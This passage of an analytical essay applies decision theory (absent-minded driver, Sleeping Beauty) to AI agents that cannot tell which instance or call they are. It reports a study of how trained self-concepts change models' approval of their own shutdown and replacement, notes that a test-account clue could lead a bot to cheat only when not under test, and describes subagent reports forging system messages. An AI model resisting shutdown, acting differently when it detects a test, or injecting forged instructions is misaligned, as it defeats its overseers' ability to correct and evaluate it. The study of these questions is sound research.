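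Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied what a model means by "I". They trained separate versions of five open models to identify with their weights, the running instance with its live context, the model family, their goal or their preferences. For each of these self-concepts, they used 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that covered only what the model is and when it ends, with no wishes or plans. They then described a separately running deployment with the same weights, memories, goal, preferences and tools, and asked the model whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether the model would approve of being shut down and replaced.

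| Self-concept | Calls an identical deployment itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A sixth version, the only one to include memory, identified with its weights, tools, access and memory together. It described the identical deployment as itself in 85 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the model.

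The training changed the answers without changing the facts in the question, so the answers measure a learned way of using the word "I". The question also stated that a second deployment existed and which one was the model's own, so there were no clues to interpret. Agreeing that they are "the same self" would not help ten samples work out which of them is the third. Still, the result could matter when instances share records. A model that counts every instance running its weights as itself might read "I sent the email" in another instance's log and treat the act as its own. Hao and Ho did not test this. They trained each version only once, and the models chose between fixed options in imagined situations.

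Self-reports also depend on the examples in a model's context. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. Examples taken from the wrong source shifted the reports toward that source's answers. If reports about role behave similarly, a subagent whose context contains many messages from a planner might describe itself as a planner.

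### Labels, counters and logs

An explicit role label is the simplest remedy, since it takes one line. It belongs at the end of the context, because forks with different labels at the top no longer share a beginning and lose the saving that Qwen Code is designed for. Labels fail when software copies them into a context where they are no longer true, as in Codex. They can also be forged, since a subagent's report might include text that looks like a system message or the start of a new turn, and the planner could mistake it for a genuine one. Recent versions of Claude Code therefore scan each report and insert a backslash into such text before the planner reads it.

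An attempt counter is almost as short, but something outside the instance has to keep it. If the software counts only its own automatic retries, a new subagent that the planner starts for the same task may read "attempt 1". If a user rolls back a chat, the counter helps only if the rollback doesn't reset it. Even a correct counter shows only that an earlier attempt began. An instance on attempt 2 of the refund email still doesn't know whether the first email went out, so it should check. A number is enough to tell parallel samples apart, and they can use it to divide the work.

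An instance can learn more from a shared log, but the log also adds text to its context. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns of "context pollution", in which exploration notes, test logs and other intermediate output bury the useful information and can make a session less reliable. Even with a complete log, an instance can't find its own position unless the software marks the current entry. It can't rely on recognizing its own style either, because earlier research that Hao and Ho cited found that models had little consistent ability to recognize their own outputs.

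If an instance sends an email and then logs it, a dropped connection between the two steps leaves the log with no record of the email. It is safer to log the intention before sending and the result afterward. An instance that retries the task and finds an intention without a result can then check whether the email was sent.

For most jobs, a short label, an attempt number and a record of actions with outside effects should be enough. In general, though, it is hard to choose the best information to restore. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a designer can restore only a limited amount of memory, finding the most valuable part is computationally hard, even with a single decision-maker.

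### Reasons to withhold information

Berker and colleagues measure the value of recall as the payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. For the delegation example, this is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. Their measure counts only the benefit of recovering what the decision-maker itself once knew or did. In one of their games, the best expected payoff is 2/3 with poor recall and 3/2 with perfect recall. It rises to 2 if the player also learns the outcome of a chance event that it never observed. A shared log can provide both kinds of information, so its total benefit may be larger than the value of recall.

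Extra information never lowers the payoff for a single decision-maker who follows the best policy, because the policy can ignore it. In that case, the reasons to withhold information are practical. A long log takes up space, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier discussion may give a less biased opinion. But when other people respond to what an instance knows, the information itself can do harm.

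Berker and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a customer, Alice, and an investment bot, Bobble. Alice can walk away or trust Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets small compensation. If it behaves, it gains access to her money, which it can invest honestly or steal. If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it has to follow the same rule at both stages.

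Some invented payoffs show how this works. Let the bot earn 2 for investing honestly, 3 for stealing, and 0 if the trial exposes it or Alice walks away. If it cheats with probability x at each stage, its expected payoff is:

(1 − x) × [2(1 − x) + 3x] = 2 − x − x²

This is highest when x is 0, so the forgetful bot never cheats. Alice can trust it, and both of them gain. With perfect recall, the bot would behave during the trial and then steal the money for a payoff of 3. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving the bot with 0 and herself without her profit. Berker and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, giving one player perfect recall can make every player worse off by an arbitrarily large factor. In this example, though, even the forgetful bot would sometimes cheat if theft paid more than 4.

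Bobble doesn't know its own position, and a developer who tests a model before releasing it may rely on the same kind of ignorance. Alice's trust is justified only if the bot really can't tell which position it is in. A single clue, such as a test account's name, would restore the incentive to cheat.

Privacy is another reason to limit what an instance can learn or keep. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers a seller of secret information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. An AI instance could inspect it for him and forget it if there is no sale. Other instances could check its reasoning for leaks. The paper suggests a similar use in auctions, where an auctioneer who forgets the losing bids can't exploit them later.

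The seller also needs proof that the buyer has not kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running the instance in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Outsiders can verify which program is running there. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing timing and patterns of memory use.

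Protecting private data rarely requires hiding an instance's role. A planner that handles refunds for twenty customers can give each subagent one customer's file and tell it that it is one of twenty subagents and is on its second attempt. The subagent then knows its place in the job without seeing other customers' records.

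## Turning clues into probabilities

An instance may read every clue in its context and still be unable to tell whether it is the first call or the second. To weigh its options, it needs a probability for each possibility. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two rules for assigning these probabilities. The rules give the same answer unless one run can pass through an information set more than once, as happens in the delegation example.

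### Frequency beliefs and per-run beliefs

Frequency beliefs come from counting calls over many runs of the job under a fixed policy. Let r(h) be the probability that a run reaches decision point h. An instance in an information set then gives h the probability

r(h) ÷ (the sum of r over all decision points in the set)

In 900 runs of the delegation example under its best policy, where each call delegates with probability 2/3, there are 900 first calls and, on average, 600 second calls. First calls make up 900 of the 1,500 calls, so an instance should put probability 3/5 on being first. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the similarity is only in the notation. The denominator is an expected number of visits, which can exceed 1 and is 5/3 here.

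Per-run beliefs start from the run as a whole. Each run keeps the probability it had before the job began, and the instance divides that probability equally among the decision points the run visits in the set. If w(z) is the probability of run z, and n(z) is the number of times it visits the set, the probability of being at h is

(the sum of w(z) ÷ n(z) over runs through h) ÷ (the sum of w(z) over runs that visit the set)

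Of the same 900 runs, 300 stop after one call and 600 have two. An instance assigns probability 1/3 to being in a short run, where it must be the first call, and 2/3 to being in a long run, where it is equally likely to be either call. Its probability of being the first call is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

| Probability of delegating | First call, by frequency beliefs | First call, by per-run beliefs |
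|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For a delegation probability p, the two columns are 1/(1 + p) and 1 − p/2. According to Kovarik and colleagues, philosophers call the rule for frequency beliefs "generalized thirding" or "the self-indication assumption", and the rule for per-run beliefs "generalized double halfing".

### Why the probabilities depend on the policy

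Unlike the location of a fault in a program, whether an instance is the second call depends on its decisions, or at least on those of another instance with the same context, because a second call exists only if the first one delegated. Piccione and Rubinstein note that this breaks an assumption of the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice, that the state of the world is independent of the act. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a theory of self-locating beliefs, which takes a decision problem and a policy and returns probabilities.

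Trying to settle the belief and the action together can lead in a circle. A driver who has resolved never to turn assigns probability 1/2 to each intersection, so turning has an expected payoff of 2, which is better than the motel. But if this reasoning leads him to turn, he would have turned at the first intersection, so he must be there now and should drive on. If he would drive on, though, he could be at either intersection, and the argument starts again.

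An instance can break the circle by holding the policy fixed while it computes its belief. To do this, it estimates how its model actually behaves in this context, which may differ from how it should behave. If the model delegates 95 percent of the time when it sees the truncated brief, the frequency belief in being first is 1/1.95, or about 0.51, whatever the best policy is.

Parallel samples leave less to estimate, because the software sets the number of instances before any of them acts. Suppose half of all jobs run one instance and half run eight, all with the same context. In 100 jobs there are 50 lone instances and 400 in groups of eight, so an instance with frequency beliefs assigns a probability of 400/450, or 8/9, to being in a group. An instance with per-run beliefs assigns 1/2, since half of the jobs run eight instances, and splits that equally among the eight places, giving each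 1/16.

The refund email falls between these cases. If 5 percent of runs include a retry, the frequency rule gives an instance a probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 percent, of being the retry. The per-run rule splits the probability of those runs between the two instances, which gives half of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent. But if only one role per run receives the ambiguous brief, no split is needed and both rules give the same probability.

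### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Most of the argument over these rules concerns one example. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) imagines researchers who put someone to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Frequency beliefs give 1/3, which philosophers call the thirder answer, and per-run beliefs give 1/2, the halfer answer. Piccione and Rubinstein had already published a tree with the same structure and declined to choose between the answers. For AI instances, heads corresponds to a job with one sample and tails to a job with two.

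The main argument for 1/2 comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Before she fell asleep, she gave heads a probability of 1/2. She knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and has no reason to change that probability.

Thirders usually begin with the long run. If researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga adds an argument that needs no repetition:

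1. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favor either day. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Tuesday.
2. The researchers could just as well wake her on Monday first and toss the coin that night. This should not alter her confidence in heads.
3. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and should give heads 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Monday.
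4. The three possibilities are equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

Elga accepts the odd consequence that Sleeping Beauty's confidence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she learns nothing new about the world. He argues that her position in time has become relevant to how the coin landed, because if it is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed heads.

Zhang (2026) defends the halfer answer in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, objecting that the long-run argument confuses an outcome's weight with its probability. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, even though the coin lands heads half the time. Zhang also rejects the third step of Elga's argument. If the coin is tossed on Monday night, someone who learns that it is Monday also learns that the coin has not been tossed yet. This doesn't hold if the toss is on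 Sunday, and in that case a halfer who learns that it is Monday should raise the probability of heads to 2/3.

The first objection is right about coins, but a thirder is asking about the present waking, and a third of wakings follow heads. The figure of 2/3 comes from giving 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings. Those are the halfer's own numbers, so the calculation shows that the halfer position is consistent but gives a thirder little reason to adopt it.

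The same consequence looks stranger in the delegation example. Under the best policy, per-run beliefs assign probability 1/3 to being a first call that will do the work and 1/3 to being a first call that will delegate. If a call then learned it was first and updated in the ordinary way, it would expect to delegate with probability 1/2, even though it is about to choose at random and will delegate with probability 2/3.

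An instance can avoid this problem by applying the per-run rule afresh to its new information set instead of updating its old probabilities. The call that learns it is first then correctly expects to delegate with probability 2/3, and Sleeping Beauty gives heads 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. The "double" in double halfing refers to these two answers of 1/2. Zhang rejects this approach, arguing that the coin does not change after Sunday and ordinary updating should therefore apply. But the formula above implies it, since the formula always refers to the instance's current information set.

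Double halfing has its own problem, which matters more for language models than for sleepers. In a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, with a die roll deciding the order. Each run now contains at most one red waking and at most one blue, so the per-run rule gives heads a probability of 1/3 whether she sees red or blue. Zhang agrees with both figures but denies that they settle her belief before she looks, because red and blue both occur if the coin lands tails. On this view, she knows before looking that she will lower her probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, whichever color she sees.

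If every instance in the one-or-eight example has a random serial number in its context, per-run beliefs jump from 1/2 to 8/9, even though the number is unrelated to the size of the group. This happens because a group of eight is eight times as likely as a lone instance to include any particular number. Randomly sampled reasoning has nearly the same effect once it is long enough that no two instances write the same thing. A designer can restore the 1/2 by merging contexts that differ only in such details, but then the answer depends on how the designer draws the tree. Frequency beliefs are 8/9 with or without such details. Real contexts are full of irrelevant identifiers and timestamps, which is a good practical reason to prefer the frequency rule.

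Not everyone joins one of the two camps. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues that both are mistaken and proposes a hybrid.

### Bets and the money pump

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that per-run beliefs expose a decision-maker to "a sort of 'money pump'", a series of bets that look good one at a time but lose money overall. For example, each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who judges the bet by itself expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. She wins $1.10 on heads, but on tails she wakes and accepts twice, losing $2, so she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment. A thirder expects each bet to lose 30 cents and refuses.

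The halfer could still get lucky in a single experiment. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock removed the luck by adding a bet placed on Sunday. In Zhang's description, the Sunday bet wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, while each waking bet wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails, with a tiny bonus to make every bet attractive. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way, apart from the bonuses.

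Per-run beliefs can also lead someone to refuse a good bet. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections he cannot tell apart. The probability that the car will pass both is 1/4 before the trip and, by frequency beliefs, 1/3 at an intersection. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad purchase before the trip and a good one at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues check this over the whole trip and find that buying a ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average. By per-run beliefs the probability is still 1/4 at an intersection, so a passenger who judged each ticket by itself would refuse to buy and miss that gain.

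Examples like these might be picked to suit one side. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, looks for something more general, but first warns that a poor result need not mean the beliefs were wrong. In his example, there is no coin toss and Beauty is certain to wake on three days. She presses a button each day, and the total payment depends on how often she presses "right": $200 for never, $300 for once, nothing for twice and $100 for three times. She assumes that she does the same thing on the other two days. Whether or not she presses "right" on those days, pressing it today adds $100. Under causal decision theory she therefore presses it every day and gets $100, instead of the $200 she would get for never pressing it. Yet nobody disputes her belief that each day has probability 1/3.

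Conitzer avoids this problem by considering only additive games, where no action affects how often Beauty wakes or what she knows later, and each action contributes separately to the total payoff. In every such game, causal decision theory with frequency beliefs gives the highest expected payoff, as calculated before the game starts, but with halving it sometimes does not. The proof is that each waking contributes to the total in proportion to the probability of the coin result that led to it, and frequency beliefs weight the wakings in a set in that same proportion.

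The refund email is an additive game, and its best plan was to check the outbox if a duplicate is more than 21 times as bad as the delay. An instance that uses the frequency belief, a 1/21 probability that it is a retry, gets the same threshold by weighing only its own attempt. With the per-run belief of 1/40, it would check only if a duplicate were more than 40 times as bad as the delay, and so would send too many duplicates.

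Halfers can reply that believing heads to degree 1/2 does not oblige Beauty to accept even odds, an argument Zhang takes from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and Rachael Briggs. If the coin landed tails, she faces the same bet twice and will presumably answer it the same way both times. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she counts both losses. In Piccione and Rubinstein's bet, she then weighs a half chance of winning $1.10 against a half chance of losing $2, expects to lose 45 cents and refuses. Briggs also constructed a set of bets that guarantees a loss to a thirder who reasons evidentially, because such a thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her belief and once in the stakes.

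The reply works against the money pump, but Conitzer shows that it fails in another case. Suppose a fair three-sided coin decides whether someone wakes once in a red room, once in a blue room, or once in each. "Left" pays 3 in the first two cases, and "right" pays 2 per waking in the third. Always choosing "left" earns 2 on average, and always choosing "right" earns 4/3. An evidential halfer in the red room assigns probability 1/2 to waking once and 1/2 to waking twice. If she also takes her choice as evidence of what she does in the blue room, she values "right" at 2 and "left" at 1.5, so she chooses "right", the worse policy. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by letting a choice count as evidence only about decisions in the same information set. That restriction is less natural for a language model, since the same weights will often produce the same choice in two contexts that differ by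 one word.

Zhang also suggests that Beauty could refuse to take part in the experiment once she sees how the bets will affect her. An instance generally cannot refuse to be started, and Zhang concedes with this reply that the bets would work on anyone who stayed.

In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) defends thirding by arguing that a person who bets repeatedly should care about the growth rate of her wealth rather than her average winnings, because a bet that gains money on average can still ruin someone who stakes too much on it. If Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails, at even odds, at each waking, her wealth multiplies by (1 − b)(1 + b)² over one heads experiment and one tails experiment. This is largest at b = 1/3, which gives growth of about 9 percent per experiment. A thirder who considers one waking at a time also stakes 1/3, while a halfer who does so stakes nothing.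 Abramowitz also constructs bets that leave such a halfer poorer whichever way the coin lands.

But the evidential reply applies here too. A halfer who counts both tails bets maximizes the same expression as the planner and also stakes 1/3. Each bet in this literature tests a belief rule together with a way of counting consequences, so none of them can establish which belief rule is correct.

Per-run beliefs also have an advantage, which is that they keep the value of the best policy steady. In the delegation example, that policy is worth 4/3 before the job starts, and under per-run beliefs it is still worth 4/3 afterward. Piccione and Rubinstein report an observation by Grove and Halpern that, under frequency beliefs, the value rises as soon as the driver reaches an intersection, even though he knew he would reach one. It rises to 1.6, so he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to end the trip,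 though he thought that offer fair in the bar. The higher figure is harmless if one remembers that it is an average over calls, and that the successful runs count twice because they get past the first call.

### A clue that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that each call in the delegation example also sees a clue, such as the style of the brief, that looks either planner-like or subagent-like. The clue is right with probability q, independently at each call. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and are not measurements of real systems.

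There are now two information sets, one for each kind of clue, so a policy is a pair of numbers. Let a be the probability of delegating on a planner-like clue and b the probability of delegating on a subagent-like one. The first call delegates with probability

D₁ = qa + (1 − q)b

and the second, if it runs, with probability

D₂ = (1 − q)a + qb

With the same payoffs as before, the expected payoff is D₁ × [4(1 − D₂) + D₂], or D₁(4 − 3D₂).

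The simplest way to use the clue is to follow it, with a = 1 and b = 0. The payoff is then q(1 + 3q), which is 2.72 when q = 0.8. At that value of q, the job fails in 20 percent of runs, ends in a good repair in 64 percent, and ends in a poor repair in 16 percent.

To see whether some randomness would help, raise b slightly above zero. This rescues runs in which the first call sees a wrong clue, which happens with probability 1 − q. Such a run would have failed, and is now worth 1 + 3q on average. It also spoils runs in which both calls see the right clue, which happens with probability q², because the second call then sometimes delegates and loses 3. The net effect per unit of b is

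(1 − q)(1 + 3q) − 3q² = 1 + 2q − 6q²

This is positive for a weak clue and reaches zero at q = (1 + √7)/6, or about 0.61. Beyond that point, the best policy has no randomness. Always delegating on a planner-like clue is best whenever the clue is more accurate than a coin toss, so only b changes with the clue's accuracy.

| Clue is right | Delegate on a subagent-like clue with probability | Expected payoff | Value of the clue |
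|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.19 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.68 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0 | 2.17 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0 | 2.72 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

The value of the clue is the best payoff with it minus the best payoff without it. In the first row the clue is worthless, and the policy shown is one of several that delegate two thirds of the time overall. A clue that is right 80 percent of the time is worth about half as much as a perfect label. The same gain in accuracy adds more value when accuracy is already high. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.35, and going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.67.

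The instance's beliefs follow from the same policy. At q = 0.8 the first call always runs and the second runs in 80 percent of jobs, so before the clue the frequency odds of being the planner are 1 to 0.8. A clue that is right four times as often as it is wrong multiplies or divides these odds by 4. After a planner-like clue they are 5 to 1 for planner, a probability of 0.83. After a subagent-like clue they are 3.2 to 1 for subagent, a probability of 0.76. The second probability is lower than the clue's accuracy because there are fewer second calls than first calls. The per-run probability of being the subagent is also 0.76 after a subagent-like clue, since no run under this policy shows that clue twice. After a planner-like clue, the per-run probability of being the planner is 0.90, because some runs show that clue twice.

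A designer doesn't need to know q precisely. Following the clue is the best policy when q is above 0.61, and only slightly worse than the best just below that. At q = 0.55 it gives 1.46, against a best possible 1.48, and even with a worthless clue it gives 1.25 against 1.33. This tolerance is useful because the small models in *Instrumenting Failure* stated probabilities that were far from correct.

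How the errors at the two calls are related matters much more. Suppose they always coincide instead of being independent, so that both calls get the right clue 80 percent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Following the clue then gives 3.2, because the second call does the work whenever the first has delegated. If software copies the first call's clue into the second call's context, as Codex once did with role messages, both calls always get the same clue. That clue is still right for one of them, but no policy can then beat the 1.33 available without it.

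## Whether to keep to the plan at the moment of action

In the delegation example, the designer can calculate beforehand that each call should delegate with probability 2/3, and put that plan into the prompt or the training. But when a call begins and works out how likely it is to be the first, the plan no longer looks best. In 1997 the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published a symposium on whether the absent-minded driver should keep to his plan. Most contributors thought he should, but they disagreed about why.

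### A plan without randomness

Piccione and Rubinstein first pose the problem for a driver who cannot randomize. A model also cannot randomize when the software always takes its most likely output. The best plan is then to always delegate, which gives a payoff of 1.

Under this plan, a call that reconsiders is equally likely to be the first or the second, so doing the work seems to be worth 2, twice as much as delegating.

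A call that acts on this result ruins the job. The first call has the same context and reasons the same way, so it attempts the repair itself and the payoff is 0.

In their reply to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein insist that the paradox arises in full in this version. They argue that rationality concerns a choice among given options, and that these need not include a random device.

### A plan with randomness

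The problem remains if the calls can randomize. Suppose a call gives probability f to being first and considers a new delegation probability p, for itself and for any later call. If it is the first call, the job is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was before the run. If it is the second, doing the work pays 4 and delegating pays 1, so the job is worth 4 − 3p. The expected payoff is therefore:

f × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − f) × (4 − 3p)

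When f is above 3/7, the expected payoff is greatest at p = (7f − 3) ÷ 6f. This equals the planned 2/3 only if f is 1, meaning the call is certain that it is first. Piccione and Rubinstein find such a belief unreasonable. Frequency beliefs set f to the share of calls that are first, which is 3/5 under the plan. The best choice is then p = 1/3, and switching to it seems to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

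But if calls actually delegated with probability 1/3, fewer runs would reach the second call. The frequency belief would then change, and another review would recommend a different policy.

| Calls now delegate with probability | Belief in being first | New probability that looks best | Its payoff, judged by the call | Its payoff, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
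| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 5/12 | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| 4/9 | 0.69 | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |

The revisions stop when the policy that looks best is the one the calls already follow. Substituting f = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best choice gives p = (4 − 3p)/6, so p = 4/9. In the driver's story, the driver leaves the highway with probability 5/9 at each intersection. This is the only policy that the review leaves unchanged, but its expected value, calculated beforehand, is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the plan. The job fails in 56 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent under the plan.

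The same review can lead a decision-maker to abandon the best plan even when that plan involves no randomness. In Piccione and Rubinstein's decision tree with two information sets, one of which can be entered twice in a single run, the best policy is deterministic and yields 1. On reaching the set that can be entered twice, a decision-maker may expect 1.5 from taking the opposite action everywhere, though doing so from the start would yield 0.

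These losses come from the second half of the formula, which assumes that if the call is second, the first call delegated under the old policy, whatever rule the present call adopts. But if the review leads every call to adopt a new rule, the first call followed it too, so more jobs failed before a second call could start.

When Piccione and Rubinstein's decision-maker reconsiders his plan, he can change what he does now and later but not what he did earlier. They admit that this assumption is naive if he can revise the plan again at the next intersection. The assumption is also odd in the delegation example, because the first call cannot add anything to the brief and so cannot pass on a new rule. If the second call follows the same new rule, it does so because it has the same weights and context, and then the first call's rule is no more fixed than the second's.

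### Reviewing only the present action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the intersection differ from those in the bar, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They observe that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, and that he knows whatever reasoning is right there is also right at the other one. He should therefore ask whether a different action here would be better, assuming he follows the plan at the other intersection.

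In the delegation example, a call that follows the plan assigns probability 3/5 to being the first call. If it does the work, the payoff is 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, an average of 8/5. If it delegates as the first call, the second call will do the work with probability 1/3 and delegate with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 2. If it delegates as the second call, the payoff is 1. The average payoff from delegating is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Since both actions have the same average payoff, the call has no reason to depart from the plan.

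A policy that passes this review is action-optimal. In the delegation example, the only such policy is to delegate with probability 2/3. If calls delegated more often than that, the present call would do better to work, and if they delegated less often, it would do better to delegate. At 4/9, the probability that passed the previous review, delegating is worth 2.15 to the present call and working is worth 1.23.

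Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same review in their original paper, with thanks to Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson, and proved that every planning-optimal policy passes it. The proof needs frequency beliefs. With per-run beliefs, a call that follows the plan assigns probability 2/3 to being first. Delegating is then worth 5/3 and doing the work only 4/3, so the plan fails the review.

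The result also depends on the instance knowing exactly which information set it is in. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, relaxes that assumption and constructs a planning-optimal policy that isn't action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver of this sort, who knows where he is at the first intersection but can't tell which intersection he is at when he reaches the second. A model could behave similarly if the first call's brief were headed "first call" and the model, on the second call, inferred nothing from the missing heading.

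#### Ties and bad habits

The tie at 8/5 shows that the plan is acceptable, but an instance can't work out the plan from the tie. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an article on the reference site Arbital, derives the same tie and asks how an indifferent agent would arrive at that particular mixture. If both actions are worth the same, always doing the work seems as good for the present call as randomizing. But if every call always did the work, every job would fail. An instance can therefore use the review to check a policy, but must get the policy from somewhere else.

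Bad policies can also pass the review. Suppose two parallel samples each write half of a program and need to use the same date format. If both use format A the payoff is 1, if both use format B it is 2, and if they differ it is 0. Always using B is planning-optimal. But a sample that expects the other to use A gets 1 by using A and 0 by using B, so always using A is action-optimal too. Choosing B with probability 1/3 also passes, though its expected payoff is only 2/3. Tewolde and colleagues point out for a similar case that the shortfall has no limit, because the inferior policy stays action-optimal however much one raises the best policy's payoff.

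Aumann and colleagues accept this. In their view, the driver has to coordinate his actions before he starts out. If he planned the best policy, or by mistake planned another action-optimal one, he should follow his plan. If he planned nothing, or something that is not action-optimal, he will have to think hard at the intersection. The same advice suits a model whose developer trained it to always use format A. A single sample that switches to B breaks the program, even though everyone would gain if all the samples switched together.

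#### Is a change of mind a single event?

Aumann and colleagues regard the idea that the driver can now control what he does at a future intersection as a kind of wizardry. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein make the same complaint about Aumann and colleagues' view. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" persuades the driver that a change now is a single event that gives no evidence about what he will do later, when the circumstances will be identical.

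A language model's weights and context fix the probabilities that a call will delegate or do the work, and each call then samples its own action. Two calls with the same weights and context can sample different actions without either changing its policy, and the samples can be independent. It therefore makes sense to vary one call's action while holding the other's policy fixed. But a call can't change the underlying probabilities alone, because an argument in its reasoning that makes it more likely to do the work is just as likely to appear in the other call's reasoning.

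Even an occasional change of mind is therefore part of the shared policy. Suppose a model follows the plan in 70 percent of samples, and in the other 30 percent accepts an argument for delegating with probability 4/9 instead. Each call then delegates with an overall probability of 0.6, and the job is worth 1.32 instead of 1.33. The loss grows as the model accepts the argument more often. If it accepts the argument in every sample, the job is worth 1.19.

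### Two agents who take each other as given

Gilboa also arrives at the plan, but without a planning stage. His game between two agents, each equally likely to act first, has one equilibrium in which both follow the same policy. In that equilibrium, each agent exits with probability 1/3. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that this is essentially Aumann and colleagues' argument in another form.

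To see why, take 600 runs of the delegation example with two agents, A and B, who both delegate with probability 2/3. A goes first in 300 runs. B goes first in the other 300 and passes the job to A in 200 of them. A therefore acts in 500 runs and is first in 300 of those, so when A acts, the chance that it is first is 3/5. This gives A the same comparison as a call in the single-agent version, and both actions are worth 8/5.

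Lipman adds that Gilboa's version clearly resolves the puzzle Grove and Halpern had raised about a plan that is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an intersection. In the same 600 runs, the total payoff averages 800, or 4/3 per run. In 100 of those runs, B goes first and attempts the work, so A never acts and the payoff is zero. The whole 800 therefore comes from the 500 runs in which A acts, an average of 1.6 per run. When A begins, it learns that it is not in one of the 100 runs with no payoff, so its estimate should rise from 4/3 to 1.6.

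Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa removes the paradox by definition, because his agents can't control what happens at another intersection. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive home as a game between two selves, each equally likely to go first. The objection is reasonable for a person on one continuous journey. It has much less force for two model calls, which really are separate runs and do not control each other. (With people the two-agent version has a practical advantage. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard experimental methods can't make subjects absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's game instead.)

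Gilboa's description is least accurate in taking the other agent's behavior as given. That assumption would be right for a job that pairs two unrelated models in random order. If the other model delegates 90 percent of the time whatever ours does, the job is worth 1.8 on average when ours always does the work, because the other model goes first half the time and usually passes the job on. The job is worth only 1.33 if ours follows the plan and delegates with probability 2/3. An instance paired with an unrelated model should therefore respond to that model's actual habits. But if both calls run on the same model, the policy being decided governs both calls, so the instance has no other model's policy to respond to.

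### Plans that other instances will keep following

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, allows a decision-maker to revise more than the present action, but only where the rest of the plan can adjust. His main example involves forgetting without absentmindedness. It can be restated as a job for a planner and a subagent:

1. The planner can apply a safe patch, worth 3, or investigate.
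2. An investigation finds, with equal probability, that the fault is in the date parser or in the time-zone table.
3. The planner can then stop with a partial fix, worth 2, or hand the job to a subagent.
4. The subagent doesn't learn what the investigation found, and has to choose which part to repair. The right choice is worth 5 if the fault is in the parser and 6 if it is in the table. The wrong choice is worth 0.

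The best plan is to investigate, then stop if the fault is in the parser or hand over if it is in the table. The subagent always repairs the table. The plan is worth 4 on average.

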